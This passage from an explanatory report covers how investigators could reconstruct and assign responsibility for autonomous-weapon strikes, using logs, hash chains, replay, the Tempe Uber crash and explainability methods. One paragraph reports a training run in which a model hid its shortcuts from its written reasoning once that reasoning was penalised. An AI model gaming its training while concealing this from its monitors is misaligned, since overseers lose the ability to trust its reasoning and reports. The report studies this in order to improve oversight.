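| Administrative investigation | A report of possible misconduct or harm, including cases short of a war crime | Discipline, changes to training or procedures, referral to criminal investigators |
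| Criminal investigation | Suspicion of a war crime | Prosecution, if there is enough evidence under national law |
| External investigation | Another state's decision to pursue a suspect, or action by an international court or UN body | Prosecution, a ruling against a state, or published findings |

External investigations vary widely. Any state can prosecute a grave breach, whoever committed it and wherever it happened. The International Criminal Court tries individuals, while the International Court of Justice decides disputes between states. UN bodies also set up commissions of inquiry, mostly to investigate human rights violations. These commissions can publish findings but cannot convict anyone.

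Only the post-strike assessment starts automatically, and not every force conducts one. It is also the last stage of planning and carrying out an attack, so the staff doing it have reason to focus on whether they hit the target. If nobody notices that the burnt-out vehicle was a lorry, and no survivor knows where to complain, there may be no other inquiry. Even when a report arrives, a strike that no person chose will probably look like a malfunction at first, so safety investigators, whose rules differ from those of the police, may be the first to examine the drone.

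### Learning from a mishap and punishing someone for it

International standards for civil aviation make preventing accidents the sole objective of an accident investigation and exclude assigning blame. The US armed forces take a similar approach to aircraft accidents. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the military cannot then use their statements to discipline them. Without that promise, a mechanic who skipped a check would have good reason to keep quiet while other crews flew aircraft with the same fault.

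The US Air Force handles the conflict by holding two inquiries. After the safety board finishes, a separate accident board can gather evidence for legal proceedings and for the public. It receives the wreckage, flight data and other factual material, but not the confidential statements or the safety board's deliberations. It has to interview the witnesses again, and this time they know their answers may be used against them.

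Suppose an engineer tells a safety board that the drone confused lorries with troop carriers in trials, and that a manager ordered the result left out of the report. The board can warn every brigade within days. A prosecutor charging the manager cannot use the statement and has to prove the same facts from emails, test data or another witness. If the board could not promise confidentiality, the engineer might say nothing, and brigades would keep using the drone.

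Supporters of the condition want it for conflicting purposes. Deveraux's database of mishaps would help people learn from them, while Boulanin and Bo want investigators to identify who is to blame. One inquiry cannot fully serve both aims, because any promise that encourages witnesses to speak also keeps evidence from prosecutors.

Separate inquiries seem better suited to autonomous weapons than to most others, because more of the evidence is data. A drone's mission log will be the same whether or not anyone promises confidentiality, so confidentiality is no reason to withhold it from a prosecutor. The same is true of test reports and decision logs written before the strike. Confidentiality would then protect only what witnesses tell the safety board afterwards. Some conflict remains, because an engineer who expects prosecutors to read the test reports may put fewer doubts in writing. And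 if the safety board finds signs of a war crime, the state must still open a criminal investigation, even if a witness first mentioned them in confidence.

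## What would a weapon have to record for an attack to be reconstructed?

A weapon would have to record its sensor data, how its software interpreted that data, the software versions and settings in use, what people had authorised, and any faults or attempts to stop the weapon. Investigators would also need documents not stored on the weapon, such as test reports and legal advice. Engineers already know how to make most of these records and how to detect later changes to them. Showing that a record is complete is much harder, because seals and signatures can't reveal what the weapon failed to record.

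### Records from the weapon

Suppose the imaginary drone has destroyed the lorry full of families. Investigators would need the camera images that its software received, because an operator's screen may show only a compressed video. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a paper on software that acts on its own, likewise lists a model's complete inputs among the things a reconstruction requires. For the drone, these would also include its position, any heat readings and any target data from other drones.

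The drone should also log every label its software considered for each object, with a confidence score for each label. Suppose it attacks anything that scores at least 0.80 as a troop carrier, and the lorry scored 0.81 as a troop carrier and 0.17 as a lorry. If the log contained only "troop carrier", investigators wouldn't know how close the decision was. The log should include objects the drone did not attack, too. If it had rejected four similar lorries in the previous ten minutes, investigators could look for what was different about the fifth.

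The log has to identify the exact software, recognition model and settings, because the same images might score 0.81 one day and 0.64 the next, after an update. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) finds that the European Union's AI Act, which requires automatic logs from high-risk civilian systems, points towards a need to prove which version of a model was running, but does not define how to prove it. A file name would not be enough, since a technician can load a different model under the same name. If someone had lowered the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 on the morning of the attack, investigators would also want to know who did it and why.

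Mission records show what people allowed the drone to do. They should contain the search area, the time limit and the permitted types of target, with the names of those who set, approved and changed them. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, suggest putting identity codes for the operator and the commander on physical keys that the weapon would need in order to work. They wanted to prove that a person had chosen each target, so that inspectors could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, would therefore keep the commands from just before a target is selected until shortly after the order to attack. That period is too short for an autonomous weapon, because the commander may have made the decisive choice hours earlier.

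An identity code shows only that someone had access. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing protocols can confirm an AI agent's technical permission to act, but not the legal authority behind it or the person responsible. The paper proposes linking each system to an identified person and to legal instructions that a computer can check. In military use, the mission plan could serve as those instructions.

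Finally, the drone should log its radio messages, its faults and any attempt to abort. The operator's console can show that an abort order went out, but investigators need the drone's own log to learn whether it arrived and what the drone did next. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that preserving enough context is particularly difficult when several AI systems work together. If one drone found the lorry and another attacked it, for example, investigators would need both logs.

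### Records about the weapon

*Accountability Capture* (2025) distinguishes records from a system, which describe how it functioned, from records about it, which describe how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it. For the drone, the second group would include the test report on lorries, the warning in the manual, proof of who received that warning, the legal adviser's notes on the mission, and the intelligence about refugees on the road. These documents would survive the drone's destruction, but someone has to preserve them as they stood on the day of the strike. If the manufacturer added a warning a week later, the new manual would make the commander look better informed than they were.

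*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record may satisfy a duty to keep logs but fail as evidence, because it does not connect events to the point a court has to decide. The drone's log may accurately show that an operator extended the search area at 14:28:50. To judge whether that was reckless, a court would also need to know what the operator's screen showed and what the operator had heard about the road.

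Schipper (2025), in *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, reached a similar conclusion from three policy documents and eleven interviews with Dutch military lawyers, engineers and other specialists. Schipper found that a proposal to oversee autonomous weapons through behaviour people can observe and audit was of limited use for judging distinction, proportionality and necessity. For example, a log can prove that the drone stayed inside its search area but not that the commander properly weighed the likely harm to civilians.

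### Making the records trustworthy

The force that launched the drone will normally hold these records, and it may have a reason to change them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, comprehensive and tamper-evident. A tamper-evident record can still be changed, but the change leaves a detectable sign.

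Investigators can put events in order only if the clocks agree. Suppose a drone's clock is running three seconds fast. The drone attacks at 14:31:06 but logs the attack at 14:31:09. If the console logs an abort order at 14:31:07, the drone will appear to have ignored an order that was actually given after the attack. Crews should therefore synchronise the clocks before launch, and the devices should log any difference they detect later.

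The drone uses a secret number, called a private key, to calculate a digital signature for each record. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the record came from a device holding the private key, and that nobody has altered it since. Investigators also need proof of custody, a list of everyone who held the memory card between the wreck and the laboratory.

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short code. The same data always produce the same code, and changing even one character produces a different code. Nobody can feasibly recover the data from the code. In a hash chain, the recorder calculates each new code from the current entry and the previous code, so each code depends on everything before it. The table shows three entries with invented four-character codes (real ones are much longer). Someone has changed the second entry's score from 0.81 to 0.98 to hide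 how close the decision was.

| Entry | Content | Original code | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:28:50, operator 7 extends the search area | 4c1e | 4c1e |
| 2 | 14:31:02, object 12 scores ~~0.81~~ 0.98 as a troop carrier | a97b | 03d8 |
| 3 | 14:31:09, drone attacks object 12 | e250 | 7f16 |

If the forger changes only the score, the second entry no longer matches its code, a97b. If the forger replaces that code with 03d8, the third entry no longer matches its own code, e250, because the recorder calculated e250 from a97b. The forger would have to recalculate every later code. Someone with full control of the log can do this quickly, so the chain is useful only if an outsider already holds the final code, e250.

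Gubrud and Altmann use single codes instead of a chain, but they solve the problem of control in the same way. The state would keep its data, and an international organisation would collect the codes, which reveal nothing about tactics. After a suspicious attack, the organisation could ask for the data and check them against the code. Altmann expects that states could hand over the data months later, when the data no longer affect the fighting. A weapon that destroys itself would send its data to the control station before it attacks. Altmann says researchers still have to work out the rules for such weapons and study how a state might cheat.

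These safeguards protect a record from later changes, but they do not ensure that it was accurate when it was made. If an enemy decoy gives off the heat of a troop carrier, the drone will sign and store a false reading. A signature also shows which key was used, but not who used it. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove who gave a command, and propose filming the operator's hands on the controls as further evidence.

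Omissions are harder to detect, because a hash chain can show that someone removed an entry but not that the recorder never made one. If the designers decided not to log rejected alternatives, or a technician disconnected a sensor before launch, every code would still match. To look for such gaps, investigators can only compare the log with other evidence, such as wreckage, satellite images and survivors' videos.

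### Running the software again

Investigators can repeat the machine's part of the attack by installing the recorded software versions and settings on a similar computer, feeding in the recorded sensor data in its original order, and comparing the results with the log. If the lorry again scores 0.81, they have good evidence that they have the right software and the inputs that mattered. They can then change one setting at a time. If the software rejects the lorry with the threshold at 0.90, the lower threshold contributed to the attack.

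A replay can produce a different result even if nobody has tampered with anything. Some programs use random numbers. Others run several calculations at once, which can finish in a different order each time. Different chips may round numbers differently, which could move a score from 0.81 to 0.79. The software may also have stored information from earlier in the flight, such as the lorry's previous positions. Investigators should therefore repeat the replay many times. If only a third of the runs result in a decision to attack, the decision was very sensitive to small differences, and the testers should perhaps have noticed this.

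Replay also becomes unreliable once the software makes a different choice from the one it made in the attack. If it would now turn left where the drone flew straight on, the recorded images no longer show what the camera would have seen. Investigators then need a simulation, which generates new images from a model of the road, the vehicles and the weather. They can use it to test, for example, whether an earlier abort order would have saved the lorry, but the answer depends on the assumptions used to fill gaps in the record.

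### The death in Tempe

Investigators have already reconstructed a death caused partly by software that misclassified a person. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, had an experimental driving system that used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings 20 months later in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

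The investigators built a timeline from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Classification and predicted movement | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Radar detects the woman; the car is doing 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | Lidar detects her |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | No response |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | No response |
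| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | No response |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | No response |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Steering around her is no longer possible; the system holds back braking for one second |
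| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | An alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No new classification | The operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The system detected the woman in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions when predicting where she would go, so it kept treating her as a new object. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber's engineers added the one-second delay deliberately because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not if it could only reduce the impact.

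The investigators could identify these design choices without explaining why the software switched from "vehicle" to "bicycle". The same might be true of a weapon. If the drone's software discarded the lorry's history whenever its label changed, investigators could find that rule in the code without understanding the recognition network.

Other records showed what the operator had been doing. She told the NTSB that she had been attending to the system's tablet just before the crash and that her personal phone was in her purse, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. Police obtained records from streaming companies that showed her account playing a television programme throughout the trip, and a camera in the car had filmed her looking down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds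 to react in time to prevent the crash.

The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also found that Uber's management had contributed. The company had switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one. Supervisors rarely watched the videos that would have shown operators using their phones, and the company had no safety division. The investigators learned this from interviews, policies and staff records, and none of it appears in the timeline.

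Some of the technical evidence came from companies with an interest in the result. Uber supplied the data and a playback of it, although investigators found that the car's movements in Uber's data matched those in Volvo's separate recorders. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its own braking system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a person walking in a straight line at constant speed. Thatcham Research, a British research centre, then tested a standard Volvo with a moving dummy, which the car either avoided or slowed significantly for.

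According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the crash, Uber also ran the original sensor data through software from September 2018. Uber reported that the newer version would have recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking with more than four seconds left. That version included many changes, so the result does not show which of them would have saved her. The data from the night of the crash were good, but because of a slight communication delay, investigators could not tell whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before the operator took the wheel.

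The investigators in Tempe worked in safety, with an intact car, a known location, a living operator, and two manufacturers that took part in the inquiry. Four days after the crash, police drove the same car down the same road at night while an officer with a bicycle stood where the woman had walked. The NTSB found the road considerably easier to see than it looked in the car's video, in which the woman appeared only two seconds before impact. After a drone strike, the weapon may be in pieces behind enemy lines, its maker may refuse to help, and investigators may be unable to reach the site for months.

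### Flight recorders and the ethical black box

The best-known recording devices built for investigators are flight recorders, which larger aircraft began to carry in 1958. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) reports that early ones stored little more than navigation data and the movements of the controls, while modern ones record over 1,000 measurements. An airliner's pilots usually decide what to do about the objects around it, but an autonomous weapon relies on software to classify those objects, and that classification is often the most important thing to record.

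In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, which would record a robot's decisions as well as its movements. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) supports the idea for robots that reason about ethical rules, arguing that a record of the robot's internal states just before an accident would show investigators exactly why it chose wrongly. This is plausible for software that follows written rules, but much less so for a trained network.

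The draft standard by Winfield and colleagues describes a data recorder for social robots, which interact directly with people. The recorder stores the name and contact details of a responsible person, followed by time-stamped entries that can include sensor readings, camera images, commands to the motors, the motors' actual positions, and each decision and the reason for it. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest.

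A weapon would need stricter rules than the draft sets in at least three respects. The draft makes nearly all operational data optional, including decisions and camera images, so a robot could comply while recording almost nothing an investigator would want. Overwriting could erase the record of the start of a long flight, when the operator set the search area. The draft also protects entries with a non-cryptographic checksum, which can catch accidental damage but not forgery, because a forger can calculate a new checksum. These gaps do not make the draft a bad standard for household robots, whose records are less likely to be needed in a war crimes investigation.

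### A test before fielding

To predict whether an investigation would succeed, officials could stage a failure and ask an independent team to find its cause. This would be better than checking a list of required records.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) shows how such a reconstruction could work. In February 2024, volunteers in Bristol acted out a warehouse accident. One wore an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps people lift heavy loads. In the story, he scuffled with a colleague, who fell. The wearer then went back to work alone, and a box fell on him when the exoskeleton lost power. Two investigators, who knew only what type of robot was involved, interviewed the actors and examined data from an ethical black box that stored 12 values every second.

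The investigators identified the power failure with high confidence, because every value dropped to zero when the wearer fell. They were much less sure about the scuffle. The log showed no arm movements, which suggested that the wearer had not pushed his colleague, but a real fault that day had stopped the recorder from logging the muscle sensors. They also struggled to interpret the data and had no exoskeleton expert to help them. They recommended adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working, because a row of zeros could also mean that the recorder has failed. They thought they should have read the log before the interviews, but warned that logs can be persuasive and misleading.

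A defence ministry could adapt this method for an unarmed version of the drone on a test range. One team would secretly choose what goes wrong in each trial, for example by installing an outdated recognition model, lowering the threshold, blocking an abort order or altering a log entry. In some trials the drone should work perfectly but a commander should send it to a road recorded in the intelligence file as full of refugees, so that the investigators cannot assume a technical fault. A second team, independent of the manufacturer and the unit, would receive only the records. It would have to identify the cause, say whose decisions contributed, and state how confident it was.

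The Bristol investigators could interview witnesses, but this team should not be allowed to, because witnesses to a real strike may be dead or unwilling to talk. In some trials, the organisers should also withhold the data stored on the drone, so that the team has only what the drone transmitted. They should count false accusations as well as missed causes, because a team that always blames the operator will sometimes be right.

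The test is limited because the organisers can stage only failures they have thought of. But it would expose missing records while the manufacturer could still add them, and it would give officials a success rate so that they need not rely on a promise. The ministry should decide what rate is good enough before it sees the results, and repeat the test after any update that changes what the drone records.

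## Can a machine-learning system's choice of target be explained afterwards?

Investigators can often identify which parts of an image affected a neural network's decision, but no current method reliably gives the full reason for it. The best evidence comes from altering the recorded image and running the same software on it again. That may be enough for many questions about fault, although some lawyers would keep fully opaque networks out of weapons.

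### What a complete log leaves out

The imaginary drone's camera turns the road into a grid of numbers. The network multiplies these by the strengths of its internal connections, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer, which does the same, until the last layer produces a score, here 0.81 for "troop carrier". A log can hold the image and the score, and a replay can reproduce every multiplication. But none of those millions of numbers is labelled anything like "canvas roof" or "muddy track". The same score could come from the lorry's outline, its shadow or the ground underneath.

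Engineers call a system opaque when people cannot see how it gets from input to output. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is opaque in practice when it has too many connections for anyone to check, and opaque in principle when nobody can say what the connections mean. Wood and Rebera think virtually all networks trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

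A machine-learning system can identify a target correctly from something other than the target itself. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years. Shaya trained a network on copies with the vehicle blanked out, and it still identified the missing vehicle from the surrounding ground 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

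Shaya then used a newer set of images, showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of terrain, to train separate networks on the whole image, the background alone and the vehicle alone. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 2.5%.

| What the network could see | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
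| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In new scenes, the network given the whole image did worse than the one given only the vehicle, so the background must have caused some of its errors. Nobody could have learned this from its logs in familiar scenes, because its answers there would have been accurate.

### Heatmaps

A saliency map, or heatmap, colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the system's classification. In one common version, the software calculates how much the "troop carrier" score would change if each of the network's internal signals changed slightly. It then combines the signals, giving more weight to those with a larger effect, and lays the result over the image.

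The resulting heatmap looks easy to read, but people can easily misread it. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a network processed a photograph of a dog. The heatmap showing the evidence for a Siberian husky was remarkably similar to the one showing the evidence for a transverse flute.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what the model did. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this may differ from what a person would have done with the same image. One way to test a heatmap is to delete the parts of the image that it ranks highest and see how fast the model's confidence falls. If confidence hardly changes, the heatmap was wrong about which parts mattered to the model.

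Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven heatmap methods on a network that looks for tumours in breast scans, using 116 test samples. They deleted each image patch by patch and averaged the network's confidence as the image disappeared, with a lower average counting as better. When they painted the deleted patches black, the methods designed to explain a particular diagnosis scored between 0.346 and 0.358, while random deletion scored 0.355, so the heatmaps seemed nearly worthless by this measure. When they instead made the network ignore the deleted patches, random deletion scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336. The network was right only 57% of the time, and a better one might give different results. Still, an expert witness could make the same heatmap look useless or informative by choosing how to delete the patches.

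A heatmap centred on the lorry would not prove that the drone had relied on the lorry. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that a map can highlight the target even when the model used something in the surroundings. Some misleading cues, such as colour, can also be properties of the whole image, which is why *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) left two datasets out of its heatmap analysis. If the drone erred because of the light at dusk, there would be no particular region to highlight.

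*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that a heatmap's score in the deletion test poorly predicts whether it helps people in practice, and that no method helped on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Investigators could reasonably use a heatmap to decide what to test next, but they should not present it to a court as the reason for an attack.

### Changing the image and running it again

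Investigators use a counterfactual test to examine what the network would have done if the image had been different. Once a replay has reproduced the original score, they change one thing in the image and run the network again. They might cover the lorry for one run, then restore it and replace the muddy track with asphalt for the next.

Suppose the score for "troop carrier" is 0.10 with both the lorry and the track covered, 0.40 with only the lorry visible, 0.50 with only the track visible, and 0.81 with both visible. Showing the lorry adds 0.30 when the track is hidden and 0.31 when it is visible, an average of 0.305. Showing the track adds 0.40 when the lorry is hidden and 0.41 when it is visible, an average of 0.405. The two averages add up to the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.81. The track therefore contributed more than the lorry to the label, although neither alone would have reached the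 drone's threshold of 0.80. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) used this calculation, known as the Shapley value, in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* to measure how much radar recognition depends on the ground around a vehicle.

The method's weakness is that erasing part of an image also makes the image unfamiliar to the network. Shaya describes an earlier experiment in which Belloni and colleagues erased the surroundings from images and tested a network trained on whole images. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as low as when they hid the vehicle (27%). The network may have relied heavily on the surroundings, or the blank areas themselves may have caused the errors. Investigators can reduce this doubt by making the same change in several ways, for instance with asphalt, gravel and grass, and checking whether the score moves in the same direction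 each time.

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates the procedure. It finds the part of an image that shows a named feature, such as a smile, hides it, and measures the change in the model's output. Tokas and colleagues ranked features by importance for three networks on two sets of photographs and compared the rankings with a reference. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, their method scored between 0.26 and 0.62, while the best-known method that inspects a network's internals scored between 0.03 and 0.32. The comparison favours their method because they also made the reference by hiding features, though they used separately marked regions and ran a further experiment to address this objection. Even a score of 0.62 leaves plenty of disagreement, and the method cannot hide something like lighting.

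Whoever runs the tests can also choose which results to report. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that tells a rejected applicant she would have got the loan with a higher income and two more years of work, but not that she would also have got it as a man. An experiment with census-type records simulated a provider who claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that involved sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the provider's code would have found no sign of this after checking ten cases, while checking 100 would have turned up eight that revealed it.

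The drone's manufacturer could likewise report that a lighter canvas would have saved the lorry and leave out the track. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that when the two sides have opposed interests, testing a system's decisions directly is usually better than examining its owner's explanations. Investigators should therefore have the model itself and write down which changes they will try before they see any results.

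### Tracing the error to the training images

If the track raised the score, the network probably learned that from its training images. Software can identify which ones by calculating how each image would adjust the network's connections and comparing that with the adjustment that would correct the error. Images whose adjustments go in the opposite direction probably contributed to the mistake.

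*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a cause of error in a network's training images to test whether software could find it. Researchers put a small patch on some training pictures of dogs, and then on test pictures of ships. The more dog pictures had the patch, the more often the network mistook a patched ship for a dog. For each of five such ships, the software picked out the ten most harmful training images, and its maps increasingly highlighted the patch. The method therefore found a cause the researchers already knew about, in small pictures with an obvious flaw. It is much less certain to find an unknown cause among millions of military images.

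A related method looks for the stage of development that introduced a fault into a model. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) applied it to a network that used gender as a cue when judging whether people in photographs were blonde, and reports that the method could locate the source of the fault. For the drone, this could be more useful than a heatmap, because investigators could link the stage to a team and a date. But they would need the training images and earlier versions of the model, which the manufacturer must have kept and be willing or obliged to hand over.

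### Looking inside the network

Another approach tries to name the network's internal signals. Investigators could collect pictures with and without canvas roofs, record the signals each group produces, and find the pattern that distinguishes the two groups. They would then check whether strengthening that pattern raises the "troop carrier" score. Methods of this kind scored 0.03 to 0.32 in the comparison by Tokas and colleagues, who also found that the results shift with the choice of example pictures.

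A sparse autoencoder, a newer tool, is a second network that rewrites the first network's internal signals as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People then try to name each feature from the inputs that activate it. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), sparse autoencoders have shown promise for finding simple misleading cues but often fail on data unlike the training data, frequently finding nothing. This is a serious weakness for accident investigators because unfamiliar conditions are a likely cause of accidents.

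### Written reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not be an accurate record of what happened inside the model. It is another output of the same network, and training can change it without improving the model's behaviour. "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

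If a model wrote that the muddy track suggested a military vehicle, investigators would have a useful lead, which they could check by changing the track in the model's input. If it never mentioned the track, they still could not rule out that the track had influenced its choice. They would also need the training records, to see whether anyone had rewarded or penalised the text itself.

The problem would not arise with the imaginary drone, which produces scores but no text. It is more likely to arise in planning software. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists a language model called Defense Llama among the command and targeting tools that developers had demonstrated.

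### Do investigators need the reason?

Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, argue that a state probably cannot meet its obligations under IHL while using a fully opaque weapon. After an error, they say, the force must find and correct the cause or withdraw the weapon. They also worry that opacity rewards ignorance, since designers and users who don't know how a system works can say they could not have foreseen what it did. They object only to weapons with no degree of interpretability, which is a narrower position than SIPRI's suggested ban on unexplainable algorithms.

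Wood argues that soldiers need to predict what a weapon will do, not explain it, much as a dog handler relies on a dog without knowing how its brain works. In Wood's view, training should teach soldiers when the weapon fails, and an explanation in the middle of a fight could distract them or give them false confidence. This argument is about the people who use the weapon. Extending it to an inquiry would mean that investigators need the error rates, the conditions in which testers measured them, and whatever the commander was told. But Wood accepts that explanations help engineers trace a fault, and an accident investigator does much the same job.

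If the commander ignored a warning about lorries, the documents alone are enough to show fault. The documents would also be enough if testers had tried the drone only on paved roads, the manual wrongly claimed success in all terrain, and the drone then hit the lorry on a muddy track. Investigators would look at whoever wrote or approved the manual. A ban on unexplainable networks would have kept this drone off the track, but so would a rule limiting it to the conditions in which it had passed its tests.

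Now suppose the testers did try muddy tracks, found no errors with a thousand lorries, and told the commander. The documents would suggest only bad luck. Investigators might discover, by altering the recorded image, that the drone reacts to a striped tarpaulin that none of the thousand lorries had. They could warn other units the same day and ask whether anyone had noticed the stripes in the training images. With error rates alone, they could not tell a one-off error from a fault that would recur with the next striped lorry.

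A single error rate also may not show why the errors occur. Shaya tested a network whose training images showed most vehicles, but not all, from the angle used in the test. At the largest difference in angle, the network recognised the vehicles missing that angle only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it had no images of any vehicle from that angle. It mostly mistook them for vehicles that were better represented in the training images. A ministry that added new aerial pictures of troop carriers but not of lorries might therefore make the drone more dangerous to lorries. Investigators could discover this from the list of training images and a few reruns.

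The need to investigate incidents is therefore a weak reason to exclude every network that nobody fully understands. But investigators need more than error rates and manuals. They most need the exact model, the recorded input and permission to experiment, and a state could require all three before fielding a weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) would likewise accept either logging or interpretable models as a way to help courts judge whether harm was foreseeable.

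### Accuracy against interpretability

Kwik and Van Engers expect that states will have to give up some performance to get weapons that people can interpret. Designers use trained networks because simple written rules work badly in cluttered, changing places. If an opaque drone hits fewer civilian lorries than a transparent one, insisting on transparency could lead to more civilian deaths.

One way to make a system partly explainable is to have a network score features that people can name, such as "tracks" or "gun barrel", and then combine the scores with a simple weighted sum. If a drone using this system struck a lorry after wrongly detecting tracks on it, investigators could see that error in the scores. They still wouldn't know why the network had made it.

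The loss in accuracy depends on where testers measure it. In Shaya's experiment, hiding the background lowered accuracy by about two percentage points in familiar scenes and raised it by eight in new ones. The network given only the vehicle was no easier to interpret, and with an accuracy of 30.8% it would be useless in a weapon. But the result suggests that tests in familiar scenes overstate the value of letting a network use any available clue.

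Models with similar accuracy scores can also behave differently. Shaya compared the original network, first trained on ordinary photographs, with one first trained on about 180,000 radar images. They scored almost the same on whole images, but the radar-trained network was four to six points better at naming the vehicle when it was not in the image, which suggests that it relied more on the background. A ministry that compared only their accuracy would have had no reason to notice this difference.

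### Weapons that go on learning

Engineers can freeze a network after training or let it keep learning in use. Continued learning might help a drone cope with new decoys, but it could ruin a later investigation. Wood and Rebera warn that if a system can rewrite its own program while operating, people may be unable to tell with certainty what code was running. The drone would have to save or transmit the state of its network at the moment of the attack, because a copy from that morning might score the same lorry differently.

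Learning after deployment would also weaken the legal review. Two identical drones could learn different things over a month, and the reviewers would have examined neither in its current state. Repeated reviews could help, but each would have to cover whatever the weapon might learn before the next one.

A frozen network can still perform worse when conditions change. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert, and they warn that a model's performance can decline after fielding. Old test results are then a poor guide to what a commander should have expected, but investigators can at least rerun the same model.

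A force could let its drones collect images in the field, retrain the network at a base, and issue the result as a numbered version after a new review. The force would adapt to the enemy more slowly, which is the loss of versatility that Kwik and Van Engers expect from freezing. If engineers retrain every few weeks, as Wood and Rebera note of machine learning in general, a new version may replace the old one before anyone has finished reviewing it.

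## If the facts are known, can anyone be held responsible?

Someone can sometimes be held responsible, depending on the facts. Complete records could help convict a commander who knew that civilians would die, and could justify disciplining one who ignored a warning. Records cannot establish guilt if nobody was at fault, and current law makes it hard to punish some people even when they were at fault.

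*Mind the Gap* (2015), by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, is more pessimistic. It argues that criminal and civil law would usually fail to hold any individual accountable for unlawful harm by a fully autonomous weapon, and that states should therefore ban such weapons. Its main reason is that a machine cannot have criminal intent, and the people behind it will seldom have intended or foreseen what it did. Missing evidence is only a small part of the argument.

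Human Rights Watch used "fully autonomous" to mean machines that nobody could meaningfully control, and it wrote that none existed yet. The legal basis for holding someone responsible is stronger when a commander chooses the place, the time and the type of target.

### One minibus and four records

Imagine a battalion fighting on the territory of a neighbouring state. Its commander sends a loitering munition to search a stretch of road for mobile missile launchers for ninety minutes. The software classifies a minibus with luggage on its roof as a launcher, and the munition dives on it and kills nine passengers. Both states have joined Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Investigators have the images, the scores, the test reports, the orders and every message. These records could show any of four things:

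- The commander knew that the munition would very probably hit civilians, and launched it anyway.
- The commander ignored a warning that the munition sometimes mistakes minibuses for launchers.
- The company that developed the munition concealed a trial in which it had made this mistake.
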